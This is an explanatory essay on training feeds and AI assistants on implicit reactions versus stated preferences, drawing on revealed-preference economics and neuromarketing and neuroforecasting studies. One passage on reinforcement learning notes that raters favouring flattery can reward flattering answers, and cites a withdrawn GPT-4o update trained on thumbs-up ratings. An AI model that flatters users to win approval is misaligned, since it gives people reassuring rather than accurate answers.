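# Training AI systems on implicit reactions or on stated preferences: lessons from neuromarketing

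## Implicit signals, stated preferences and considered wishes

Neuromarketing uses methods from neuroscience, such as brain scans and eye tracking, to study how people respond to products and advertisements. Marketers took it up because surveys and focus groups often predict sales poorly, and they hoped bodily reactions would reveal what people leave out of their answers. Companies that run social media feeds and AI assistants face a similar choice. They can train their systems on what users say they want or on what users do (clicks, replies, viewing time, return visits). Stated preferences and behavior often conflict, and either can differ from what the person would want on reflection.

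Suppose someone says in a survey that they want less outrage in their feed. That evening they reply to an infuriating post and spend an hour arguing. The next morning they regret it. The survey answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked directly. The reply points towards a revealed preference for more outrage, meaning a preference inferred from what a person chooses or does. A considered preference is what the person would choose with adequate information, a good range of options and enough self-control, and nobody has observed it here. The regret is evidence about it, but the person reports that regret in a particular mood, and it may have more to do with lost sleep than with the post.

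Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, illustrate the gap between revealed and considered preferences with the many users who complain about heated online arguments but still engage with the posts that provoke them. These users may underestimate how much the habit harms them over time, have nothing better to turn to, or give in to an impulse. Only the last is a failure of self-control. A user with nothing better in the feed might reply calmly to an outrageous post and still prefer a different feed.

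An implicit signal is a reaction recorded without asking the person for a judgment, such as brain activity, gaze, a click, a return visit or dwell time (how long a person lingers on an item). A self-report is a person's answer to a question, such as a rating or a stated intention. The reply to the post is an implicit signal. "This user prefers outrage" is an inference from that signal, and it depends on assumptions about what else was on offer and why the user acted.

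### Inferring preference from choice

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure that people expected from them, but nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and by the 1930s many economists worked only with rankings of options. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not follow him that far, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. Economists nevertheless continued to infer people's preferences from their choices.

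The method gets its content from a consistency requirement that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks X from a menu that also contains Y, they must never pick Y and reject X from another menu that contains both. People can easily have good reasons to break this rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor hurries home. The visitor's choice between tea and going home reversed because the second menu revealed something about the friend. The example is relevant to feeds, where a ranking system chooses the menu and the user never sees most of the alternatives.

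An observer can use revealed preferences without believing that people choose well. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a 2024 review of ways to elicit preferences, compares the strictly behaviourist reading to a formula that predicts the path of a falling leaf without implying that the path is good or bad. Welfare economists went further. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?* (2022), they agreed until the 1980s that the preferences people revealed in choice also measured their welfare. Behavioural research then showed that actual choices shift systematically with details irrelevant to anyone's welfare.

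### How watching and asking mislead

In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices are a poor guide to their actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Retirement savings plans at four companies show the effect of passive choice. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Their wish to save probably didn't differ that much. Most people took whatever the default was, as they may do with a video that plays automatically.

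Timing creates a subtler problem, which Beshears and colleagues illustrate with a small example. An action brings a loss of 4 units immediately and a gain of 6 units one period later. If a person gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later period, which economists call present bias, the plan is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = +1 well in advance, and the person intends to go ahead. When the moment comes, the loss is immediate, so the same plan is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1 and the person backs out. If the loss is closing an app at ten o'clock and the gain is a rested morning, the person will plan at noon to stop at ten and will still be scrolling at eleven. Choices can support both preferences, since at noon the same person might well have set a timer that locks the app, but a company that logs only the scrolling will miss the preference for stopping.

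Asking people what they want can also mislead. In the same paper, two-thirds of survey respondents at one company reported that they were saving too little. A third of those said they planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Economists have traditionally dismissed such answers because people face no consequences for answering wrongly. The way a question is asked also matters. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) describes a classic result by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in which participants chose one gamble over another, then put prices on the two that implied the opposite choice. An investigator who used only one of these methods would have got a firm result without noticing the conflict.

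Beshears and colleagues give good reasons for still giving self-reports some weight. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed in the previous year, stopping for at least a day. Neither their smoking nor their stated wish would give an accurate picture of these smokers on its own. Researchers can also collect self-reports when there is no relevant behaviour to observe, for example by asking a diner four hours before dinner how many courses they plan to eat. People can also report how confident they are in a choice. Investors who picked low-fee index funds were more confident than those who picked high-fee ones, so asking about confidence may help identify choices that deserve less trust.

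Considered preferences are harder to identify than implicit signals or stated preferences. The philosopher Richard Arneson described them as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is not easy to work out what these would be for an actual person. One partial substitute is to remove the default and require a decision. When a firm did this with its savings plan, enrolment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, somewhat closer to the opt-out rate. Another is to give more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as those with years of experience, probably because they are inexperienced rather than because they prefer to pay fees.

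### Neuromarketing and its founding claim

Consumer researchers measured bodily reactions long before the word "neuromarketing" existed. *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures*, a 2019 review, traces measurements of pupil dilation to the 1960s and recordings of television viewers' brain waves to the early 1970s. It dates the first official neuromarketing study to 2003.

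The most common tool in neuromarketing is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Of 76 studies in the 2022 review *Consumer Behaviour to Be Considered in Advertising*, 38 used EEG and 20 used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. EEG tracks changes within milliseconds but locates them poorly, and it barely detects activity deep in the brain. fMRI is slower and far more expensive, but it can pick out small, deep regions such as the nucleus accumbens, which becomes more active when a person anticipates a reward. Researchers also track gaze, heart rate, facial muscles and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats and can increase with either fear or delight.

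The case for neuromarketing equipment rests on the claim that people cannot or will not report what moves them. Their unwillingness is mostly social, because they want to give answers that make them look good. They may also misremember, have trouble putting a feeling into words, or have limited access to their own mental processes. *Neuro-insights*, a 2025 systematic review, collects most of these criticisms of surveys and focus groups. Pradeep, Sathya Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuroscience of Marketing*, add that about 95% of cognitive and emotional processing is unconscious. This figure is widely repeated in the trade, but they cite no source for it. Even if it were right, it would not show that a scanner can recover a preference, since most unconscious processing presumably has little to do with what anyone wants to buy.

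Recording a reaction also does not show what it means. A brain region that responds to rewards may respond to other things too, so activity there does not establish that the person liked the advertisement. Neuroscientists call this the problem of reverse inference, and Pradeep and colleagues count it among the field's persistent weaknesses. They recommend using neural measures alongside surveys and observed behaviour.

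### Three things a signal can be right about

Whether a signal is good depends on what someone wants to know. Prediction is about what the measured person will do next, such as whether a woman in a scanner will buy the chocolate in front of her, and researchers can check it against her later choice. Marketers usually care more about forecasting, which is about what a crowd of mostly unmeasured people will do and can be checked against sales or downloads. Researchers call it neuroforecasting when they use brain activity from a small group to forecast the behaviour of a separate, larger population. A third aim is to learn what the person would want on reflection. No later event settles that, so investigators have to piece it together from regret, delayed questions and choices that people make under better conditions.

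A simple sum shows how a signal can hit one target and miss another. Let gᵢ be how strongly person i would favour an item on reflection, and let eᵢ be the extra push, up or down, from impulse, habit, defaults or bad information. What the person does depends on both:

cᵢ = gᵢ + eᵢ

An observer who wants to predict one person's choices needs all of cᵢ, including the errors. Across a large crowd, the average choice is the average of g plus the average of e. If the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, they cancel, and the average choice is close to the average considered preference. But an error that people share remains in the average however large the crowd is. Beshears and colleagues give the example of workers who put their retirement savings into their own employer's stock, which workers on average mistakenly rate as less risky than a diversified fund.

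Sales figures also reflect impulses that many buyers share but would reject on reflection. A signal that captures such an impulse can therefore forecast the market very well and, for the same reason, be a biased measure of what people would want on reflection. It can even predict aggregate behavior better than the choices of any one person in the sample, because individual tastes average out. Some fMRI studies report roughly this pattern.

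The sum assumes that a settled gᵢ exists. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* (2020) notes an unresolved dispute over whether people already have preferences that can be revealed or construct them at the moment of choice. If people construct them, there may be several defensible answers to what a person "really" wanted from the evening, and the answer given will depend partly on the conditions under which the person is asked.

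### Feeds and assistants

A marketing study usually only measures a reaction. In *Neuromarketing and the gaming consumer*, Jimenez-Duarte and Castilla-Cebrian (2026) distinguish this static measurement from dynamic design, in which the measurements shape the product itself, and which they think raises separate ethical concerns about autonomy. Feeds and assistants are dynamic in this sense, because the user's recorded reaction helps determine what the user sees next.

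A large platform first gathers a pool of candidate posts by quick rules of thumb. A heavier model then estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will take each of several actions, and the platform ranks the posts by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Lazar and colleagues write that the sum may also include predicted survey answers and the outputs of classifiers that enforce the platform's policies, and that a final pass adjusts the list, for example to add variety. The actions in the sum are forms of engagement, and the company chooses the weights. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. An infuriating post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.65 and ranks above the photo. Suppose the company then adds an item-level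 survey, which asks about one specific post (such as "was this worth your time?"), and gives it a weight of 2. If the model predicts that 50% of similar users would say yes for the photo and 20% for the infuriating post, the scores become 1.3 and 1.05, and the photo ranks first. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the ranking depends on the weights.

Platforms also watch retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Jimenez-Duarte and Castilla-Cebrian caution against treating engagement as a stand-in for retention. Only six of the 54 findings they tallied on players and consumers concerned continued use. Retention reflects more of a person's life than a click does, but people also return to things they wish they could give up.

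An AI assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text, and developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward signal), and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score often comes from a second model, the reward model. To build it, developers have people read two responses, A and B, and pick one, then fit the reward model r so that the chance of someone picking A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, that chance is about 88%. Training usually also penalises the assistant for straying too far from the original model. If raters tend to favour flattering answers, flattery raises the score just as accuracy does.

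Developers can also base the reward on feedback from live users, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. A thumbs-up resembles a self-report because the user gives it deliberately to show approval, but it doesn't answer a specific question and usually comes within moments of reading. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer about a rash does not yet know whether the rash will clear, and might judge the answer differently if asked a week later.

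## Brain scans and self-report compared as forecasts of crowd behaviour

One of the first results in neuroforecasting came from research on peer influence. Adolescents lay in an fMRI scanner, listened to 15-second clips of songs by little-known musicians on MySpace, and gave each song one to five stars. In *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, Berns and Moore (2011) later compared the ratings and brain activity of 27 participants with sales up to May 2010 for the 87 songs that had sales figures they could find. Average activity in the nucleus accumbens had a correlation of 0.32 with sales (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.11 for the average star rating.

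The correlation of 0.32 between accumbens activity and sales may not differ reliably from the correlation of 0.11 between ratings and sales, even though only the first is statistically significant. With 87 songs, the difference has a p-value of about 0.15 if liking and accumbens activity were unrelated, and about 0.09 if they correlated at 0.3. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) The brain forecast was also worse at identifying hits, which a record company would most want to predict. With a hit defined as 15,000 copies sold, a model based on brain activity correctly classified 80% of the flops but only 30% of the hits. Berns and Moore call the forecast modest and suggest that more detailed questions might have worked better than star ratings.

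Research on health campaigns pointed to a different brain region, the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead and helps people weigh up what an option is worth to them. *Neurophysiological Profile of Antismoking Campaigns* cites studies linking activity there with the success of anti-smoking campaigns, measured in clicks and calls to quit lines. A stronger brain response can also predict less success. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* reports a study in which researchers showed smokers web banners from a real campaign and compared their brain activity with known patterns for negative emotion and vividness. The banners that produced the closest matches got fewer clicks. Because both the region and the direction of the effect can vary, a researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can find an apparent forecast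 in random noise. Later researchers mostly named their regions in advance.

### The Kickstarter experiment

Berns and Moore's participants rated songs but bought nothing. To compare each participant's choices with those of a market, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, had people spend real money in the scanner. The market was Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund their projects. A project fails if pledges don't reach its target in time.

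The researchers took 36 documentary films that had recently gone up on the site, so nobody yet knew which would succeed. Thirty people, aged 23 on average, received $5 to spend on top of their pay. In the scanner, they saw a picture for each film for two seconds and a short description for six, then had four seconds to press "yes" or "no" to funding it. Afterwards the researchers drew one film at random, and if the participant had said yes to it, the money went to that film. This gave people a reason to answer honestly. They said yes to about 14 films each. After leaving the scanner, they rated how much they liked each film, how likely it was to reach its target and how it had made them feel. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 films had reached their targets.

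The researchers then fitted classifiers, statistical models that sort cases into yes or no. They generally fitted each one to 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. They also repeated the experiment with 32 other people and 36 other films.

| Information in the classifier | Participants' own choices | Kickstarter outcomes | Kickstarter outcomes, repeat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (plus average choices, for Kickstarter) | 86.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
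| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% | 59.3% |

Ratings were far better than scans at predicting what each participant would fund, and adding the scans to the ratings did not improve the predictions. But the ratings had an advantage because participants gave them after choosing. Someone who has just agreed to fund a film may rate it highly to be consistent, or because they remember agreeing. Ratings collected before the choices would probably have predicted less well, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much. The scans came from the eight seconds before each choice, and a single reading from one person's brain is very noisy.

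For Kickstarter the order reversed. Activity in the brain regions predicted 59.1% of outcomes correctly, while ratings and choices together did not reliably do better than chance. Participants' average choices had a correlation of −0.15 with the outcomes, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An economist who relies on revealed preference would expect those choices to be the best guide to the market, since they came from the same kind of decision with real money at stake. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex had helped predict people's own choices, but only accumbens activity forecast the market. A classifier using whole-brain activity reached 67%, with each film left out in turn and classified by a model fitted to the others.

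### Checking the result

The design has several strengths. The researchers scanned people before the market outcomes occurred. They took the locations of the brain regions from earlier publications, so they could not adjust the locations to fit these films. The accumbens result also appeared again in the repeat experiment.

But with only 36 films, the gap between 59.1% and 52.9% amounts to about two films. Only 14 of the films in the repeat experiment reached their targets, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 22 of the 36, or 61.1%, the same accuracy as the brain classifier. The researchers tested their accuracies against 50%. They describe balancing the numbers of yes and no cases when they classified people's own choices, but not when they classified market outcomes. Unless they also balanced the market outcomes, the 61.1% is not evidence that the scans beat always guessing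 "no".

Genevsky and colleagues tested the difference between brain and behaviour directly, which Berns and Moore's two correlations do not do. The brain-region model fitted the outcomes better than the behavioural model, with p-values of 0.039 in the main experiment and 0.037 in the repeat. Those values match a standard test for whether extra variables improve a model, which assumes that the larger model contains the smaller one. Neither model here contained the other, so the p-values are hard to interpret. The researchers also report the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit, penalises extra variables and does not need one model to contain the other. The brain model scored better by about 2 points both times, a slight advantage.

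The type of picture also predicted funding rather well. In the main experiment, 83% of films advertised with a face reached their targets, compared with 50% of those advertised with text and 17% of those advertised with a place. With 12 films of each kind, a rule that predicted success for every face, predicted failure for every place and guessed at random for text would be right for about 26 of the 36 films, or 72%, which is more accurate than the whole-brain classifier. This comparison is unfair to the scans because the rule was written after the results were known, and the accumbens finding held when the researchers adjusted for picture type. Still, a marketer would want to know what scans add to the most easily obtained facts about a film, and comparing scans with self-reports doesn't show that.

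### Why a scan might travel further than a choice

Genevsky and colleagues explain the reversal with the affect–integration–motivation framework, which divides a choice into three stages. Suppose a participant sees a photograph of an old fisherman on the page for a documentary. She first has a quick emotional reaction, which shows up in the nucleus accumbens if it is pleasant excitement and in the anterior insula if it is closer to alarm. Next, while her medial prefrontal cortex is active, she integrates this feeling with other things, such as her dislike of slow films and her doubts that the project will reach its target. The result motivates her to press "yes" or "no". The timing in the Kickstarter scans fits this account, because accumbens activity began to separate the films people would fund from the rest before prefrontal activity did.

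The important claim is that people's early feelings resemble each other more than their later considerations do. Many people will warm to the fisherman's face, but few will have this woman's particular history with slow films. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, put this into a formula. A person's final valuation of an option, U, is the sum of a part that people share and a part that is particular to them:

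U = V(shared) + V(individual)

Economists have long used models of this kind. The new proposal is that accumbens activity mostly tracks the shared part, while choices and ratings reflect both.

An example with invented numbers shows when this would matter. Suppose that, from film to film, the shared part has a variance of 1 and the individual part has a variance of 9. One person's valuations then correlate with the shared part at only 1/√10, or about 0.32. Now average the valuations of 30 people whose individual tastes are independent. The individual variance shrinks to 9/30 = 0.3, and the average correlates with the shared part at

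1/√(1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.88

So even when individual taste accounts for nine-tenths of each person's valuation, 30 people are enough for a good forecast, and nobody needs a scanner. But suppose the 30 people are all students, with tastes in common that the wider public lacks. Say this adds a variance of 3, which averaging within the group can't remove. The correlation falls to

1/√(1 + 3 + 0.3) ≈ 0.48

Recruiting 3,000 students would raise it only to 0.50. In this example, the unrepresentative sample lowers it far more than individual quirks do. A brain measure that picked up only the shared part would avoid this problem, even if it were noisy in each person, because averaging would remove the noise.

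The example also shows that random differences among 30 people could hardly explain why their average choices had no visible relation to market results on Kickstarter. For the theory to hold, either these young participants had very different tastes from Kickstarter's backers, or success on the site depends heavily on things that have little to do with a film's appeal, such as how many friends its maker has. The second possibility should also make forecasts from brain scans less accurate.

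### Testing the explanation on new audiences

If the explanation is right, forecasts based on participants' choices should get worse as the crowd becomes less like the participants, while forecasts based on accumbens activity should stay accurate. To test this, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson reused scans from the crowdfunding research and from a study of online videos. In the video study, participants watched clips from two YouTube science channels and could skip the rest of a clip after a few seconds. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, both their brain activity and their behaviour had predicted how long other people would watch a video online, but only brain activity had predicted its popularity.

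The researchers then built new "markets" from online panels. They asked 2,956 people to choose between pairs of the crowdfunding films, and 992 people to watch the first 15 seconds of each video and say whether they wanted to keep watching. They split each panel into quarters by how closely its members matched the people in the scanner on characteristics such as age, sex, education and employment.

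The crowdfunding films showed the expected pattern. In the closest quarter, the choices people made in the scanner forecast the panel's preferences with a standardised coefficient of 0.44, meaning that a film one standard deviation more popular with the scanned group was 0.44 standard deviations more popular with the panel. In the most distant quarter, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. The coefficient for accumbens activity was 0.61 in the closest quarter and 0.64 in the most distant. Choices and scans worked best together in the closest quarter, where they jointly explained 36% of the differences between films, compared with about 20% for either alone. Adding scans to choices therefore improved the forecast even when the sample was well matched.

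The video results support only part of the explanation. The accumbens coefficients were again steady, at 0.47 and 0.51. But the coefficients for choices in the scanner were 0.07 in the closest quarter and −0.19 in the most distant, and neither differed significantly from zero. Because these choices failed as forecasts even in the closest quarter, a poor demographic match can't be the main reason they failed. The difference between the tasks may have mattered more, since people in the scanner decided when to abandon a clip while the panel answered a question about continuing.

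Finding one coefficient significant and another non-significant is weak evidence that they differ, so Genevsky and colleagues tested the drop in forecasting power directly. When they pooled both experiments, the forecasting power of choices depended on the demographic match (p = 0.012), but they found no evidence that the power of accumbens activity did (p = 0.56). They also resampled the data from each experiment 10,000 times. In about 97% of the samples, the choice coefficient fell by more than the typical fall in the accumbens coefficient. The resampling comparison is better evidence than two separate significance tests, but it ignores the uncertainty in the typical accumbens fall by treating it as a fixed number.

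Accumbens responses to the same films were significantly consistent across participants, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 means complete consistency. Prefrontal responses scored 0.27, which was not statistically significant. The scores for the videos were similar, at 0.41 for accumbens responses and 0.20 for prefrontal responses. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but with so few films and videos, they could be partly due to chance.

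The cost of a forecast depends partly on how many people must be scanned. The researchers drew random groups of different sizes from the people they had scanned, and concluded that 20 to 25 people were enough. The accumbens result typically became statistically significant with 14 people for the films and 23 for the videos. These figures come from data in which the effect had already appeared. Scanning more people gives a cleaner average response to each film, but the number of films still limits how precisely anyone can measure the link between the scans and the market.

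The panels are also a weak substitute for the markets in the original studies. Their preferences correlated with the original outcomes at 0.12 for the films and 0.24 for the videos. With 36 films, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the panels and the markets might agree moderately or not at all. Panel members risked no money of their own, unlike the shoppers in a German study of chocolate sales.

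*Neural signals predict information sharing across cultures* (Chan, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea with nationality instead of demographic match. In a scanner, 44 students in the United States and 50 in the Netherlands read summaries of *New York Times* articles and rated how much they wanted to read each article. The researchers compared these ratings and scans with the number of times people had shared each of the 96 articles on Facebook. They had published their hypotheses and forecasting models before collecting the data, which left them much less room to choose an analysis that made their results look better.

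Self-report did well here. Across the individual responses, ratings and a score built from selected brain regions had the same coefficient, 0.08. When the researchers averaged responses by article and put both measures into one model, the brain score added information to the ratings. Among the Americans, however, ratings had a coefficient of 0.37 and the brain score 0.22. Among the Dutch, ratings dropped to 0.13 while the brain score stayed at about 0.24. If most of the sharing took place in the United States, as seems likely for American news, this is roughly what we would expect from the shared-feelings account. It also means that asking people was at least as good as scanning them when the sample resembled the crowd. The American ratings predicted sharing better than the Dutch ratings, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the brain scores of the two groups did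 not differ significantly. Chan and colleagues infer that brain signals generalise better, but they don't report testing whether the national gap was larger for ratings than for brain scores.

Their study also shows the risk of more ambitious uses of scans. Besides the model based on a few regions chosen from theory, they built one that used 5,137 small points across the brain. Its coefficient was 0.80 on the data used to build it but only 0.01 on new people and new articles, because it had learned chance patterns in the original data. A company that showed a client only the first number would mislead the client about how well the forecast works.

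### Pooling sixteen data sets

A single experiment covers so few films, songs or articles that it makes sense to combine data from several experiments. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025) pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI data sets, with 572 participants, 739 messages and 21,688 trials. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals, film trailers and YouTube videos. For each message, the data included participants' reactions, usually from survey questions, and a measure of a larger group's response, such as clicks, donations or views.

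More effective messages were associated with greater activity in brain regions involved in reward and in mentalizing (thinking about what others think and feel). This was true whether effectiveness was measured among the people scanned or in the larger groups. The scans also added information about the larger groups that participants' own answers did not contain.

Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* reports that activity in brain regions associated with emotion tracked how large audiences responded but did not predict the responses of the people scanned. The formula above allows for this. If nearly everyone shares a faint emotional reaction, it will only slightly influence any one person's rating, which also reflects mood, memories and a wish to seem sensible. Across a large audience, those personal influences cancel out and the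 shared reaction remains. The result came from an exploratory search of the whole brain, so it needs a test on new data before anyone relies on it.

The findings on mentalizing are harder for the account to explain. The medial prefrontal cortex belongs to the mentalizing network, and in the crowdfunding and video studies its activity failed to forecast the crowd's behaviour, supposedly because it handled personal considerations. In the pooled data, however, activity in the network did forecast the behaviour of large audiences. Differences between the messages may explain this. People share an article or join a campaign partly because of what others will think, and such social considerations may be common to many people even if they arise late in the decision. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson allow for this with "market matching", the idea that different markets call on different stages of choice.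 That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If activity in either the accumbens or the prefrontal cortex may generalise, researchers have to say which will do so before they see the market outcome.

The effects were small. The researchers told Dolan (2026), for *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that the effect size for large audiences was d = 0.22. This is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and for groups of equal size it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, or roughly 1% of the variation in how well messages did. An effect this small might be profitable for an advertiser choosing among hundreds of versions of a banner, but it is close to useless for choosing between two films. The effect also varied by type of message, and the researchers could not explain why.

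Dolan suggests that brain activity is a better guide to wide appeal than people's own opinions. Scholz and colleagues claim less, writing in their summary of the paper only that scans provide "complementary information". The difference matters when deciding whether to replace a survey with scans or add scans to it. The researchers also caution that most participants came from rich Western countries and that the study found associations but did not show that the brain activity makes messages effective.

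The 16 pooled data sets are also not fully independent, because all of them came from the co-authors' own experiments. Brian Knutson co-wrote the crowdfunding and video studies, the 2025 test on online panels and the pooled analysis. Emily Falk took part in the news study and earlier anti-smoking work and helped lead the pooled analysis. Such overlap is normal in a small field with expensive equipment and doesn't imply wrongdoing, but it means that much of the evidence shares the same habits of design and analysis. If a laboratory elsewhere tried this and found nothing, its data would not be in the pool. The researchers have published their data and code, so outsiders can at least check the calculations.

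### Stock prices

Stock prices should be harder to forecast, because when many investors can see that a price will rise tomorrow, they buy today and push it up early. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) scanned 34 people while they watched the price charts of 14 unnamed companies and decided, day by day, whether to bet a dollar on a rise. The researchers then registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 39 people and 14 other stocks. The prices were from 2015, so the "forecasts" concerned days that had already passed.

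Participants' bets did not forecast the next day's price in either experiment. Accumbens activity did in the first experiment (p = 0.028) but not in the second (p = 0.96). The first set of stocks had tended to reverse direction from one day to the next, and the researchers chose the second set to remove this pattern, which may be why the accumbens result disappeared. In both experiments, activity in the anterior insula was higher just before a price changed direction.

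A classifier that combined scans, bets and price history correctly predicted 59% of price movements when the researchers fitted it to the first experiment and tested it on the second, and 64% when they did the reverse. These figures should be treated with caution because the 140 price movements in each experiment came from 14 stocks over the same few weeks. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so these amount to far fewer than 140 independent tests. In the second experiment, adding the scans and bets to the price history did not significantly improve the model. Stallen and colleagues also point out that, to use this method, an investor would have to scan people immediately before the price moved.

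The insula finding is the better evidence because it was replicated in a preregistered study. But the predictive region has varied with what was being forecast. It has been the accumbens for songs and films, a network that includes the prefrontal cortex for news and campaigns, and the insula for stocks. A company with a new kind of product would need sales figures to find out which region predicts its sales, so it could not use the scans to forecast those figures in the first place.

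### From the crowd back to the person

The experiments are reasonable evidence that scans of a few dozen people can contain information about a crowd that isn't in the same people's ratings and choices, at least when those people differ from the crowd. The amount of information is small. The evidence that scans can replace self-report, and not just supplement it, comes mainly from the crowdfunding and video studies.

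A scan is still not a good way to learn what a particular person wants. In the Kickstarter experiment, activity in the selected brain regions predicted people's own choices only 57.8% of the time. Their ratings did much better, even after a generous discount for having been collected late. According to the researchers, the accumbens signal is useful for forecasting crowds because it leaves out much of what is particular to each person, which would also make it worse at predicting individuals. For example, a woman who has promised herself not to give to any more film-makers this year may respond to the fisherman's face like everyone else, but her promise would affect both her answer and her choice.

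The experiments also provide very little evidence about considered preferences. Their outcomes were pledges, sales, clicks, shares, views and prices, and the researchers did not ask the backers a year later whether they were glad to have paid. The part of a valuation that people share can include weaknesses as well as wants, and accumbens activity may reflect both.

Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find our brains are powerful* mentions the hope that understanding how the brain promotes choice will help people act in line with what they want to do. To study that, researchers would have to record what people want to do separately, perhaps by asking them before the scan and again some weeks after. They could start with small loans to strangers. Genevsky and colleagues note that loan appeals with a happy face, which can increase accumbens activity, are more likely to attract money.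 If someone asked lenders in a calm moment what should decide who gets a loan, most would probably mention need or the chance of repayment, and few would mention the smile. A scan may forecast lending better because it registers the smile's influence, which most lenders would leave out of their answers.

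## Sales data and cheaper body measures

The crowdfunding and video studies compared brain scans only with answers and choices from the same few dozen people. A retailer has other information, such as its price records and surveys of a thousand or more customers. *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers* (Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues, 2026) compared scans with both, using sales from a large German supermarket chain.

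In this chain, each store's manager decides whether to stock a new product before shoppers can choose to buy it. The researchers followed 56 food and drink products across nearly 7,000 stores. They tried to forecast the share of stores that would stock each product and its average sales in those stores.

*Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products* (Varga, Tusche and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the data collection. The researchers surveyed 1,451 people who matched the chain's customer base, and each person rated 12 products. Respondents said how much they liked a product, whether many customers would buy it and, once they knew the price, whether they would buy it themselves. Another 44 people, a convenience sample of students, decided in an fMRI scanner whether to buy each of the 56 products at three different prices, with real money. The researchers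 measured activity in the ventral striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens), the medial prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula.

The survey was the best guide to what managers would stock. *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that adding the survey to data on prices and promotions cut forecasting errors by 11.3%, while the scans did poorly. The most useful single question, the researchers explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don’t)*, was whether other people would buy the product, which is much the same question store managers have to ask themselves.

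The scans predicted sales best, reducing forecast error by about 18% compared with a model that used market data alone. If that model missed sales by 50% on average, for example, an 18% reduction would bring the average miss down to 41%. The advantage was largest, and statistically significant, for products that consumers rated as innovative. People's stated intentions were accurate for familiar items but unreliable for new kinds of product. The journal article's abstract describes the same pattern without giving percentages.

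### Checking the sales forecast

According to the 2021 version, Varga and colleagues fitted their models to 34 products launched before November 2016, then forecast weekly sales per store for 17 launched later. They measured the average error as a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast of 15 bottles when a store sold 10 would be a 50% error.

| Information in the model | Average error | Improvement on baseline |
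|---|---|---|
| Average sales of older products (baseline) | 84% | |
| Purchase decisions in the scanner | 82% | 1.7% |
| Customer survey | 81% | 3.3% |
| Price, promotions and product type | 69% | 18.0% |
| Brain scans | 60% | 28.6% |
| Survey and scans | 85% | −2.1% |
| Price, promotions, product type and scans | 55% | 34.1% |
| Everything | 51% | 38.6% |

The 28.6% improvement from scans in 2021 and the 18% in 2026 have different baselines. The first is measured against a guess based on older products, and the second against a model that already includes the price. In the 2021 data, adding scans to the market data cut the error from 69% to 55%, or by about a fifth, which is close to the later result. The researchers had changed their statistical methods by 2026, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on one technique, though it still depends on one chain and one group of 44 students.

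Even the model that used every source of information had a forecast error of 51%, which rose to 63% when the researchers removed one bestseller from the 34 products. Adding information sometimes made the forecasts worse. The model that combined scans and survey did worse than the baseline because it fitted seven variables to 34 products and picked up chance patterns. Scans were more stable, and beat every other single source of information in all four of the researchers' robustness checks.

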